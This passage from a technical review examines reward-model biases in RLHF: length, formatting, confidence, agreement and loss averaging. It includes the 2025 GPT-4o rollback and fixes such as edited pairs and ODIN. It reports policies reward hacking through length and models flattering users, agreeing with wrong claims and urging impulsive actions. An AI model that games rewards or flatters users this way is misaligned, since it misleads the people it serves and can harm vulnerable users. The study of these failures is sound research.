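Developers have since curated their preference data partly to remove this bias. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models for it. Four are recent, three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family and one Llama-based model that the RewardBench 2 team released. The fifth dates from 2023 and uses DeBERTa, a model designed to classify text rather than generate it.

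The researchers used grade-school mathematics problems because a solution can be correct whether it is short or long, which is seldom clear for a chat answer. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct attempted each problem 100 times, and the researchers kept one correct solution (171 words on average) and one wrong solution (184 words). The same model then rewrote the correct solution at greater length, averaging 477 words. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the wrong one.

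| Reward model | Concise correct solution (%) | Verbose correct solution (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5 | 83.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen 3 0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen 3 8B | 84.9 | 71.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 75.2 | 67.7 |
| RewardBench 2 team, Llama 3.1 8B | 81.2 | 56.2 |

The DeBERTa model can't distinguish correct from incorrect solutions of about equal length, so its 83.7% accuracy when the correct solution is verbose comes almost entirely from length bias. The newer models have the opposite bias. They score a wordy correct solution below a shorter wrong one more often than they score a concise correct solution below a wrong one, and the accuracy of the RewardBench 2 team's model is 25 points lower when the correct solution is wordy. Fein and colleagues attribute this to curation that overcorrected for length bias.

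The evidence for overcorrection comes from only two training recipes, because three of the four newer models share one. An 8-billion-parameter model also has many chances to introduce a mistake when its rewrite is nearly three times as long as the original, and a reward model that gave a lower score for the mistake would appear to penalise length.

The same models behave differently on ordinary text. On RewardBench 2, the Llama-based Skywork model's scores still had a positive rank correlation of 0.27 with length, compared with 0.61 for DeBERTa. Those figures pool answers to different prompts, which can distort a correlation. The researchers also sampled 64 answers to each of 512 chat prompts and measured the correlation within each prompt. Its average magnitude across the five reward models was 0.10. On this evidence, length bias in current reward models is much weaker than in those from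 2023, and its direction depends on the kind of text.

Reward models that score each step of a solution have a similar weakness. The reward-hacking survey by Wang and colleagues describes research in which a step's length distorted its score.

### Policies trained on current reward models

The effect on the policy can be large even when the correlation is weak. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2026) used GRPO to train Qwen 3 models, with reasoning mode off, on prompts from real chatbot users. The reward model was the Llama-based Skywork-Reward-V2 that had penalised padded mathematics. The reward was its score for an answer minus its score for a reference answer, squeezed into a range from 0 to 1. The table gives scores and average answer lengths on two automated chat tests, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval.

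| Policy | Arena-Hard score | Arena-Hard tokens | AlpacaEval score | AlpacaEval tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 4B before training | 66.6 | 1,139 | 40.1 | 737 |
| Qwen 3 4B after GRPO | 85.8 | 2,374 | 33.9 | 1,993 |
| Qwen 3 8B before training | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
| Qwen 3 8B after GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |

The 8-billion-parameter model's Arena-Hard answers grew steadily throughout training, doubling in length. Its scores rose on both Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, so the run didn't show the collapse that Gao and colleagues' curves might suggest. The smaller model gained 19 points on Arena-Hard but lost 6 on AlpacaEval, where its answers became 2.7 times as long.

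Li and colleagues blame reward hacking through length bias. Suppose, for illustration, that the lengths of Qwen's answers to one prompt had a standard deviation of 500 tokens. By the drift formula, the policy would have to diverge from the reference policy by about 275 nats to gain 1,172 tokens if the correlation between score and length were 0.10, but by only about 30 nats if it were 0.3. So if the reward model is the cause, either the policy moved very far from the reference policy or the preference for length grew stronger in the longer answers that training produced. Earlier tests on the starting model's answers would not detect this stronger preference.

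The clearest evidence that added length is not always padding comes from *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024). Wang and colleagues used REINFORCE to train Llama 3.1 70B Instruct against their best reward model, which produced Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B. Its answers on the chat test MT-Bench grew by 27%, from 1,729 to 2,200 characters. Its score on a version of AlpacaEval that corrects for length rose from 38.1 to 57.6, and its Arena-Hard score rose from 55.7 to 85.0. They conclude that the extra tokens are meaningful.

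They also caution that GPT-4 Turbo judged every test. It is widely thought to be weaker than some of the models in the comparison, so it may have missed faults in their answers. The reward model was trained on human labels, so at least no language model both labelled the training pairs and graded the results.

Results from other policies in that study suggest that the growth in answer length came more from optimisation against the reward model than from the preference data. Three policies trained on the same preferences with DPO, which uses no separate reward model, wrote shorter answers than the starting model, at about 1,500 characters. PPO produced answers of 1,843 characters. REINFORCE raised the reward much further than PPO and produced the longest answers.

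### When a longer answer is a better one

Wang and colleagues include one example in which the extra length makes the answer right. They asked eight models and their own REINFORCE policy, "How many r in strawberry?" The eight models replied in one or two sentences that there are two r's. The REINFORCE policy wrote out the ten letters in a numbered list and correctly counted three. A language model produces its answer one token at a time, so writing out intermediate steps gives it more computation to work with. A reward model that favours such answers is rewarding something useful. The example is hand-picked, though, and doesn't show how often the added text helps.

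People's preferences are a less reliable guide. Wang and colleagues explain in their survey that complex answers are hard to evaluate, and raters may take length as a sign of thoroughness even when a shorter answer would be better. In that case the reward model can match its labellers' preferences exactly and still favour answers that are worse for users.

There is some evidence that the Nemotron policy could have given shorter answers that were just as good. GPT-4o scored almost the same on the length-corrected AlpacaEval (57.5), and its MT-Bench answers were 20% shorter. The two models differ in many other ways, so this shows only that the score was attainable at that length.

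Li and colleagues' comparison is better controlled because they kept the same starting model, reward model and prompts. When they scaled down the reward for answers that were long relative to others in their group, Qwen 3 8B scored 92.8 on Arena-Hard with an average of 1,178 tokens. That is 2.2 points above ordinary GRPO at half the length, and almost exactly as long as the model's answers before training. The gain in quality was therefore real, and on this test the policy didn't need the extra 1,165 tokens.

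Fein and colleagues say that the trade-off between length and correctness is harder to measure directly in open-ended writing than in mathematics. Readers might disagree about whether a table of storage tips after an answer about stale bread is padding or the most useful part.

### Could the training loss be lengthening the answers?

Reinforcement learning can also lengthen answers through the way the loss is averaged, even when the reward has nothing to do with length. GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, A, based on the gap between the response's reward and its group's average. The original form of GRPO averages the loss over the tokens within each response before averaging over responses, so each token in a response of length T has a weight of A/T.

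Suppose a group contains two right answers, each with an advantage of +1, and two wrong answers, each with an advantage of −1. In each pair, one answer has 100 tokens and the other has 400.

| Answer | Weight per token |
|---|---|
| Right, 100 tokens | +0.01 |
| Right, 400 tokens | +0.0025 |
| Wrong, 100 tokens | −0.01 |
| Wrong, 400 tokens | −0.0025 |

Training reinforces each token of the short right answer four times as strongly as each token of the long right answer, and it discourages the tokens of the long wrong answer least. Right answers should therefore become shorter and wrong ones longer. The same arithmetic applies with a learned reward model, except that answers scoring above average take the place of right ones and answers scoring below average take the place of wrong ones.

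Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, proposed this explanation for why models' answers get longer during training on mathematics. They removed GRPO's divisions by response length and by the spread of rewards in the group, and called the result Dr. GRPO. They trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B with both methods, using a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. With GRPO, answers kept getting longer even after the reward had almost stopped improving. Dr. GRPO limited this growth and made wrong answers much shorter, with similar accuracy.

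Two other papers report the same pattern. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that training on both right and wrong answers produced longer outputs than training on right answers alone, and that the added length came disproportionately from the wrong ones. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that wrong answers tended to be longer than right ones when Qwen 3 1.7B was trained with GRPO.

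The problem also occurs in PPO implementations. Liu and colleagues examined five open-source ones and found that all of them divide the loss by response length, although PPO's formula doesn't. One of the five is TRL, which Singhal and colleagues used in 2023, so some of the growth in response length in their experiments may have come from the loss.

Loss averaging can't account for most of the results, however. It mainly lengthens answers with low rewards, whereas the reward rose as the answers lengthened, and longer answers scored higher before any policy training. On Stack, replacing the reward model with the balanced one made the policy's answers shorter than they were at the start, although the training code was the same. So changing the reward model can reverse the change in length, whatever effect the averaging has.

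Researchers also disagree about which kind of averaging is at fault. The main alternative averages over all the tokens in a group, so every token has the same weight and longer responses have more total influence. *EviRover* (2026), which concerns agents that take many steps, argues that this token averaging is the harmful choice. GRPO centres the advantages so that the positive and negative ones cancel, and token averaging upsets that balance whenever length and advantage are correlated. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) describes two runs that differed only in their averaging. One drifted towards concise answers and the other towards rambling ones. Verma blames token averaging and cites Dr. GRPO in support, but recommends a fix that restores the division by length that Dr. GRPO removes.

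Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) reconcile much of this in *Balanced Aggregation*. Under token averaging, right and wrong answers each pull on the update in proportion to their average length, so if wrong answers average 400 tokens and right ones 200, the wrong answers pull twice as hard. Averaging within each response first removes that imbalance but gives each token of a long response less weight. In tests on two models and two mathematics datasets, neither method was better in every test, and their peak accuracies differed by less than 1.5 points. Token averaging tended to do better when lengths varied widely, and worse when right and wrong answers had very different lengths.

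The effect may also be small in ordinary GRPO. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) agrees that averaging within responses shortens answers when accuracy is high and lengthens them when it is low. But it describes the impact on GRPO as not very significant, because right and wrong answers contribute about equally to each update. It finds a larger impact on GSPO, a related algorithm.

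Almost all of this evidence comes from mathematics and code, where a program checks the answer instead of a reward model, so the cause of the doubling in Qwen 3's answer length remains partly open. The GRPO formula that Li and colleagues print doesn't divide by response length, but an implementation can differ from its formula, as the PPO codebases show. Their answers got shorter under a rescaled reward, but this doesn't show whether the reward or the loss caused the growth, because a reward that penalises length would limit growth from either. They changed only the reward, and the Dr. GRPO experiments changed only the loss.

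Answers may grow longer because the reward model favours length or because the training loss is averaged within each response. A developer can separate these explanations with best-of-n sampling, which involves no training loss. If the highest-scoring of 16 answers is usually longer than the average of the 16, the reward model favours length. The policy's samples during training provide a second check. If the reward model favours length, the above-average answers in each group are the longer ones, whereas averaging the loss within responses mainly lengthens the below-average answers.

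## Style: formatting, confidence, agreement and familiar phrasing

Bold text, a confident tone and agreement with the user can raise a reward model's score, just as extra length can. Rewarding these features is harder to call a mistake, because readers sometimes want them. A numbered list suits a recipe, and an assistant should agree with a user who is right. To show that a preference for some style is a bias, researchers need to measure how much the score changes when only the style changes, and whether people's preferences change as much, but most experiments measure only the score.

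### Bold text, lists and emojis

*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) collected seven open models' answers to prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two chatbots' answers. For each feature, such as bold text, it made 200 pairs, each with an answer that had the feature and the same answer with only that feature removed. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which each of three models chose the version with the feature. A model indifferent to the feature would score 50%.

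| Model | Bold | Lists | Emojis | Exclamation marks | Links | Affirmative tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo as a judge | 89.5 | 75.8 | 86.8 | 80.5 | 87.3 | 88.8 |
| FsfairX (Bradley–Terry head) | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15.0 | 28.5 | 64.5 | 59.5 |
| ArmoRM (multi-output head) | 98.0 | 50.5 | 55.0 | 34.5 | 27.0 | 28.5 |

GPT-4 Turbo favoured every feature. FsfairX also favoured bold text, lists, links and, more weakly, an affirmative tone, while the only clear preference ArmoRM shared was for bold text. FsfairX, which is built on Llama 3 8B, gave the emoji version the lower score in about 85% of pairs, which is as much a bias as GPT-4 Turbo's preference for emojis. The percentages do not measure the size of a preference, since a bonus of 0.01 points for bold text and a bonus of 3 points would both give 100%.

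People more often choose answers with bold text, lists, exclamation marks and an affirmative tone, as GPT-4 does, but their tendency is weaker. In about 50,000 Chatbot Arena votes, 18.5% of the preferred answers had exclamation marks, against 15.8% of the rejected ones. Zhang and colleagues found no matching human preference for emojis or links, so those two are the clearest cases of an AI labeller adding a preference that people don't have. The votes don't show whether people wanted the other four features, since better chatbots may simply use them more.

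The way developers ask for AI labels also seems to affect style preferences. In UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 rated instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness separately, the formatting preferences were weaker, and exclamation marks were slightly rarer in the preferred answers than in the rejected ones.

A small number of biased labels is enough to give a reward model a strong preference for formatting. In one experiment, researchers removed every pair containing bold text or lists from a set of UltraFeedback pairs and trained a reward model on the rest. The model scored the bold version of an answer higher 57.5% of the time and the list version higher 51.0% of the time. The researchers then added pairs of otherwise identical answers in which the formatted one was labelled better. When these made up 0.7% of the data, or a few hundred pairs, the rates rose to 88.0% for bold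 text and 77.5% for lists. For lists, 0.14% was enough to reach 71.5%. This is probably because the added pairs differ only in formatting, so no other feature can explain their labels, and the remaining data contain no counterexamples.

*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports rates of 89.0% and 92.5% for a reward model trained with both kinds of biased pair. Zhang and colleagues report the same figures for their own uncorrected model, so this is probably the same result and not a replication.

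Formatting is also easy for a head to use, because the base model already represents it. *SteerRM* (2026) describes an internal feature that activates on the double asterisks that mark bold text. Similar features are in early layers and carry over from one reward model to another. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, also found that the neurons most closely tied to length, paragraph breaks, bold text and similar properties are mostly in early layers.

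A reward model's preference for formatting can carry over to the policy trained with it. Zhang and colleagues sampled five answers per prompt from Llama 3 8B Instruct, had each of four reward models pick the best and worst, and trained the policy on those pairs with DPO. All four resulting policies used more bold text and lists than before, even the one whose reward model had been trained on data without either. Methods that keep sampling from the current policy increased formatting more. One round of iterative DPO on 20,000 prompts produced about as much formatting as ordinary DPO on 60,000, and later rounds produced more. PPO also produced more formatting than ordinary DPO. The researchers counted formatted answers but didn't ask people whether the answers had become worse.

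### When style and content disagree

RM-Bench comes closer to measuring harm, because it sets style against correctness. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) explains that each correct and each incorrect answer is written in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting. In the easy split the correct answer has the more elaborate style, and in the hard split the incorrect answer does. Shinoda and colleagues report that FsfairX scored 88.4% on the easy split and 49.8% on the hard one. A 70-billion-parameter model that led RewardBench scored 92.8% and 52.4%, so its larger size did not narrow the gap. Because the styles differ in length as well as formatting, the gap reflects both.

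*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) built a similar test from real Chatbot Arena votes, using pairs in which style and the human preference conflict. Five reward models averaged 32.8%, well below chance. One of them, a 1.7-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2, scored 60.0% on RM-Bench's hard split but only 22.9% here. The reward models evidently follow style more than voters do on these pairs. The test probably overstates the error, though, because pairs picked for votes that went against style will include careless votes and near ties, and even a perfect reward model would get some of those wrong.

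Ordinary test pairs can also mislead researchers about which feature a model responds to. Shinoda and colleagues split RewardBench by whether the preferred answer had more exclamation marks than the rejected one. FsfairX chose the preferred answer in 90.8% of pairs where that answer had more and 71.1% where it had fewer, which looks like a preference for exclamation marks. But in Zhang and colleagues' edited pairs, FsfairX chose the version without exclamation marks about 71.5% of the time. Answers with exclamation marks presumably differ in other ways that FsfairX rewards, and only the edited pairs hold those differences fixed.

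### Structure, jargon and vagueness

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested four reward models on edited pairs of answers. For each of five features (length, list structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness), a language model rewrote one answer to each of 100 questions to strengthen the feature. Because rewriting introduces other changes, the language model then rewrote the altered answer back, and the researchers compared the two rewrites. Three people also judged each pair, and the majority decided. The reward models had 2 to 27 billion parameters and were all trained on the same Skywork preference data.

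The reward models chose the list version 89.5% of the time, and their choice differed from the human majority's in only about 13% of pairs. People mostly preferred the lists too, at least for these one-sentence questions, so without human judges the experiment would have made a small bias look large. With jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the majority in more than half of the pairs, which is worse than chance. The questions for vagueness were about scientific research, where a specific answer is more useful than general claims.

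Averaged over the five features, the correlation between having more of the feature and winning was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward models. The training data partly explains this difference. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one response had list structure, labellers chose it 65.5% of the time. The figure for jargon was 54.4%.

A Bradley–Terry model that fitted the second imbalance exactly would add ln(0.544/0.456), or 0.18 points, for jargon. If everything else is equal, the version with jargon then scores higher in every pair, so a high rate of choosing jargon doesn't prove that the reward model exaggerated a pattern in its training data. Even this small bonus affects a policy. Under a KL penalty with β = 0.1, the best policy multiplies the odds of a jargon-laden answer by e^1.8, or about 6. People chose the jargon version far less often when jargon was the only difference,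 probably because technical terms tended to come with expertise in the training data.

To correct the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither response had a given feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected response, and kept the original label. Fine-tuning on these pairs teaches the reward model that the feature can accompany a worse answer. Disagreement with the human majority fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, while RewardBench scores barely changed. But disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. Before the correction, the reward models had favoured lists about as often as people did and flattery less often, so reducing both preferences moved them further from human judgements. The team did not train policies with either the original or the corrected reward models.

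Flattery meant agreeing too readily with the user, and the team tested it on questions that express an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" People chose the flattering version about half the time, while GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, acting as judges, chose it roughly 75 to 85% of the time. A developer using those models as labellers would get labels that favour flattery more strongly than the four reward models did.

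### Confidence

Fein and colleagues measured how hedging affects the scores given by the five reward models from their length test. They took questions with known answers from four benchmarks and put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some answers. A good reward model should rank the plain correct answer first, then the hedged correct one, then the hedged wrong one, and the plain wrong one last.

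On average, the reward models scored a correct answer above an unhedged wrong one 22.6 percentage points less often when the correct answer was hedged. The drop was 9.4 points for the old DeBERTa model and between 22.6 and 30.6 for the four newer ones. On grade-school mathematics, the Llama-based Skywork-Reward-V2 scored a hedged correct answer above an unhedged wrong one only 26.5% of the time. Whether a model got the mathematics question right made little difference. On questions they got wrong, the four newer models still scored the direct version of the correct answer above the hedged version at least 99% of the time.

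The order of the two lowest-ranked answers, hedged wrong and plain wrong, matters most for a policy. Suppose the policy is right with probability p, and a plain answer scores 1 if right and −1 if wrong. If a hedged answer scores 0.6 when right and −0.4 when wrong, the average is 2p − 1 for plain answers and p − 0.4 for hedged ones, so hedging scores higher whenever p is below 0.6. If the hedged wrong answer instead scores −1.4, below the plain wrong one, the hedged average becomes 2p − 1.4. Plain answers then score higher at every p, so the policy never gains by admitting doubt, even when it is guessing.

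The reward models mostly fit that second case. On the mathematics questions, the four newer ones preferred the hedged wrong answer to the plain wrong answer between 0.7% and 5.6% of the time. The one clear exception was the RewardBench 2 team's model, which preferred the hedged wrong answer 62.6% of the time on a set of factual questions.

Readers may well prefer a direct answer when both versions are right, but the experiment has no human ratings to measure how strong that preference is. Ratings aren't needed to recognise an error when a confident wrong answer scores higher than a hedged right one. The study tested only reward models, so the effect on a trained policy is inferred from the arithmetic.

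### The order of options, and phrasing like a particular model's

A reward model with a head can't learn a labeller's habit of favouring whichever answer came first, but the order of options listed in a prompt can still affect its scores. Fein and colleagues moved the correct option between positions A and D. On grade-school mathematics, the standard deviation of accuracy across the four positions was between 7.6 and 27.7 points. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, it was 2.0 points or less for the three Skywork models. When the prompt listed the options in a sentence, the newer models tended to be more accurate if the correct option came first, while DeBERTa tended to be more accurate if it came last. No reader prefers an answer because of its option's position, so this bias can be judged without comparing the models with human preferences.

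The same study tested whether reward models favour text that resembles a particular language model's writing. For a response y to a prompt x, it computes

s_m = log P_m(y | x) / (length of y in bytes)

where P_m is the probability that language model m gives to the response. Some text is easy for every model to predict, so the researchers subtract the median of the same quantity over the other models in a panel of ten from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. A positive result means that the response is more typical of model m than of the others.

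They then correlated this measure with the reward over 4,800 responses to chat prompts. The rank correlation averaged only 0.08 to 0.12 in absolute value, depending on the reward model. For individual language models it reached 0.2 to 0.4 in either direction, so each reward model favours some models' phrasing and penalises others'. Correlations of 0.2 to 0.4 account for 4 to 16% of the variation in reward ranks.

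This is weaker evidence than an edited pair would give. Text typical of a strong model may also be better text, and nobody rated the responses for quality independently of their phrasing. The calculation also pools scores from different prompts, which have no common zero point. It leaves out OpenAI's and Anthropic's models because it requires token probabilities, which were not available for them.

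Fein and colleagues suggest that familiar phrasing could partly explain why Malik and colleagues' policy did better with reward models from its own lineage. This seems unlikely to be the main reason, because a bonus for familiar phrasing would raise the policy's scores from the reward model, but Malik and colleagues measured its performance on other tasks.

### Do people prefer agreement?

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for the source of sycophancy in the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's human comparison data. They fitted a logistic regression to predict the preferred response from named features. It reached 71.3% accuracy on held-out pairs, almost the same as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data (about 72%). Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the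 most predictive features, with the other features held fixed.

A preference for agreement is a fault only when the user is wrong. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to judge whether the claims in users' messages were valid and how far each response endorsed them. The table gives, in percentage points, the share of pairs in which the preferred response was more agreeable minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

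| Claims in the user's message | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF, the dataset that Sharma and colleagues used, the preference for agreement is much stronger when a factual claim is valid than when a moral one is invalid, so part of what their regression picked up may have been warranted agreement. Chatbot Arena shows the opposite pattern. Community Alignment, which sampled people across five countries to study diverse values, shows almost no preference overall. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that human feedback doesn't generally teach flattery, but they point out that a reward model could still learn to reward agreement itself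 from the many cases where it is valid.

Who labels the data may explain some of the difference. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) conjecture in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that sycophancy is worse when people judge answers to their own prompts, because they tend to prefer answers that share their misconceptions. Chatbot Arena's voters do judge answers to their own prompts, which is consistent with the conjecture, but the three datasets differ in too many other ways to confirm it.

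In Fein and colleagues' tests, the reward models did favour agreement with mistakes. The researchers kept only questions that a reward model answered correctly on its own, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The best of the five models, the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model built on Qwen 3, agreed with the wrong suggestion in 24% of cases, compared with 58% for the RewardBench 2 team's model and 63% for DeBERTa. When the suggestion was right, the Skywork model agreed 96% of the time and the RewardBench 2 team's model nearly 100%. DeBERTa agreed only 60% of the time, so its agreement hardly depended on whether the user was right.

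### From a reward gap to a sycophantic policy

Shapira and colleagues work out when such a preference spreads to the policy. Suppose a share p of the reference policy's answers agree with a user's false claim and the rest correct it. With the best policy under a KL penalty, the share of agreeing answers becomes

p m₁ / (p m₁ + (1 − p) m₀)

where m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over the agreeing answers and m₀ the average over the correcting ones. Agreement becomes more common exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. If 20% of answers agree at first and each scores half a point more than the correcting ones, the share rises to 40% at β = 0.5 and to 97% at β = 0.1.

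Comparing average scores is a good guide to how training will change a policy only when optimisation is weak. Suppose agreeing answers score 0.3 points lower on average than other answers but vary more, with a standard deviation of 1 against 0.5, and both sets of scores are normally distributed. At β = 2, agreement becomes rarer, as the averages suggest. With stronger optimisation, at β = 1, it becomes more common, because the highest-scoring answers now carry more weight and agreeing answers are overrepresented among them. A developer who tests a reward model by its averages could approve it and still get a sycophantic policy from a longer run.

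Whether a Bradley–Terry reward model favours agreement or correction depends on the average log-odds that labellers prefer the agreeing answer, not on how many comparisons each side wins. If labellers favour agreement by 60 to 40 on nine pairs out of ten, and correction by 99 to 1 on the tenth, the average is 0.9 × ln(60/40) − 0.1 × ln 99 = −0.09. The reward model then slightly favours correction, even though agreement wins most comparisons.

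To measure how often real reward models favour agreement, the team took factual questions and either added a user's mistaken belief or had the user challenge the model's first answer and ask if it was sure. For each prompt, they instructed a language model to write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. Because the answers were written to these instructions, differences in tone or detail may account for some of the gap.

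The sign of the gap predicted the effect of best-of-n selection. As n grew, agreeing answers became more common on prompts where agreement scored higher and rarer on the others. The researchers had measured the gaps on a different model's answers, so the prediction doesn't depend on one model's way of writing. A policy trained with PPO also agreed with users' mistakes more often than its instruction-tuned counterpart, but comparing two finished models doesn't isolate the reward model's contribution.

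Two controlled training runs in 2026 show the effect in policies, and in both it is small. For *BiasReducer*, Liu and colleagues trained two policies with GRPO against a 7-billion-parameter reward model and had Claude Sonnet 5 judge the results:

| Policy | Quality (1–10) | Unnecessary verbosity | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 4B before training | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.06 |
| Qwen 3 4B after training | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 |
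| Llama 3.2 3B before training | 3.85 | 0.66 | 0.06 |
| Llama 3.2 3B after training | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 |

Sycophancy rose in both policies while quality hardly changed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues instead changed the instructions given to an AI judge. They wrote grading rubrics for 20 values, such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, with one version emphasising each value and another suppressing it. They had chosen these values from 3,602 as likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers. After 1,000 steps of GRPO, Llama 3.2 3B agreed inappropriately 2.95 points more often when trained with the rubrics that emphasised the values. Randomly chosen values moved the rate in both directions, so asking a judge to reward a kind-sounding quality doesn't reliably produce flattery.

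### The GPT-4o rollback

The best-known case of sycophancy in a deployed model began on Thursday 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The rollout finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. The company changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

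OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the company trains on several reward signals at once, and that the GPT-4o update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. An earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), attributed the problem to too much weight on short-term feedback.

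A simple example shows why this is plausible. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.5 points lower than a frank one on the primary signal and 1 point higher on user feedback. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the flattering answer is 0.2 points behind. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it is 0.1 ahead, so training favours it. OpenAI published neither the weights nor an experiment that removed the new signal. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, so the account is an informed diagnosis and doesn't establish the cause.

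Offline evaluations looked good before launch, and in A/B tests the small group of users who tried the new model liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the model because the user data was positive. The A/B tests relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal used in the reward, so they were poorly suited to detecting a model that had learned to please users.

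This case is harder to classify than a preference for option A, because users did like the answers when they rated them. OpenAI objected that such answers could do harm over time, for example to people who relied on ChatGPT for emotional support, and a rating of a single reply can't measure that harm. The company said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and treat problems with model behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good.

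## Correcting the reward model or the training loop

OpenAI could undo the GPT-4o update by going back to the previous model, but a developer who wants to keep the gains from training has to correct the preference data, the reward model or the way the policy trains on its scores. Most published corrections deal with length, which is easy to count, so the methods are easiest to compare there.

### Adding pairs that separate length from content

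Singhal and colleagues balanced their data by discarding pairs, which left their WebGPT reward model barely better than guessing. The alternative is to add pairs in which length and content vary independently. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) build two kinds of such pairs by automated editing.

Suppose a reward model prefers the long answer about stale bread, A, to the short one, B. The first kind of edit keeps the content and changes the length. It cuts filler and repeated sentences from A until the result, A′, is about as long as B. If the model now prefers B to A′, its original choice probably depended on length. The researchers make K such variants of each answer and compute

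flip ratio = comparisons in which the preference reversed / all 2K comparisons

If the ratio is above one half, the pair counts as length-biased, and A′ and B are added to the training data with B labelled as better. The second kind of edit keeps the length but damages the content, for example by removing details or replacing facts, and the model learns to prefer A to the damaged version. Two answers count as equally long if they fall into the same one of five length bands. A classifier checks whether an edit has preserved the meaning.

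Kim and colleagues report that this reduced length bias and made the trained policy's answers more concise. But the new labels depend on how well the reward model scores answers of equal length. If it scores A′ below B because the editing made A′ clumsy, the procedure records a preference for B's content. Some answers also can't be shortened without losing content. If A lists eight storage tips, a version as long as B will probably have fewer.

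The extra pairs can also train a model to ignore something people value. When Bharadwaj and colleagues trained on edited pairs, their reward models moved closer to human judgements on vagueness but further from them on list structure. The method requires several rewrites and checks for every pair, and another training run for the reward model.

### A second head that absorbs length

Gaebler and colleagues could forbid a wrong sign on a rubric item because each weight corresponded to a named behaviour. The thousands of weights in an ordinary regression head don't, so this constraint can't be applied to them. *ODIN* (2024) instead adds a second linear head to the same features, trains it to track length, and discards it before policy training.

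The two heads produce a quality score, r_Q, and a length score, r_L. Three losses train them:

ranking loss = −log σ( [r_Q + r_L](chosen) − [r_Q + r_L](rejected) )

length loss = |ρ(r_Q, L)| − ρ(r_L, L)

orthogonality loss = |w_Q · w_L|

L is the number of tokens in the response, ρ is the correlation across a batch of responses, and w_Q and w_L are the two heads' weight vectors. The ranking loss is the Bradley–Terry loss applied to the sum of the two scores, so the sum has to predict which response people chose. The length loss reaches its minimum of −1 when the length score correlates perfectly with length and the quality score has no correlation with it. The orthogonality loss discourages the heads from using the same features. A quality head with all its weights at zero would minimise the last two losses, so the researchers fix the size of both weight vectors. They give all three losses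 equal weight.

The verbosity output in HelpSteer2's head put no such pressure on the helpfulness output.

The researchers trained an ordinary reward model and an ODIN reward model, both based on Vicuna 7B (an instruction-tuned Llama), on 22,065 human-labelled pairs. In 66% of the test pairs, the preferred answer was the longer one.

| Reward model | Correlation with length | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy when preferred answer is longer (%) | Accuracy when it is shorter (%) |
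|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.45 | 70.1 | 86.8 | 39.3 |
| ODIN | −0.03 | 69.2 | 82.4 | 45.4 |

ODIN almost eliminates the correlation with length, but much of the preference for longer answers remains. Based on the last two columns, the ordinary model picked the longer answer in about 78% of pairs and the ODIN model in about 73%, still more often than people did. This is probably because ODIN measures correlation across a batch of answers to different prompts, which can hide a preference for longer answers within each prompt.

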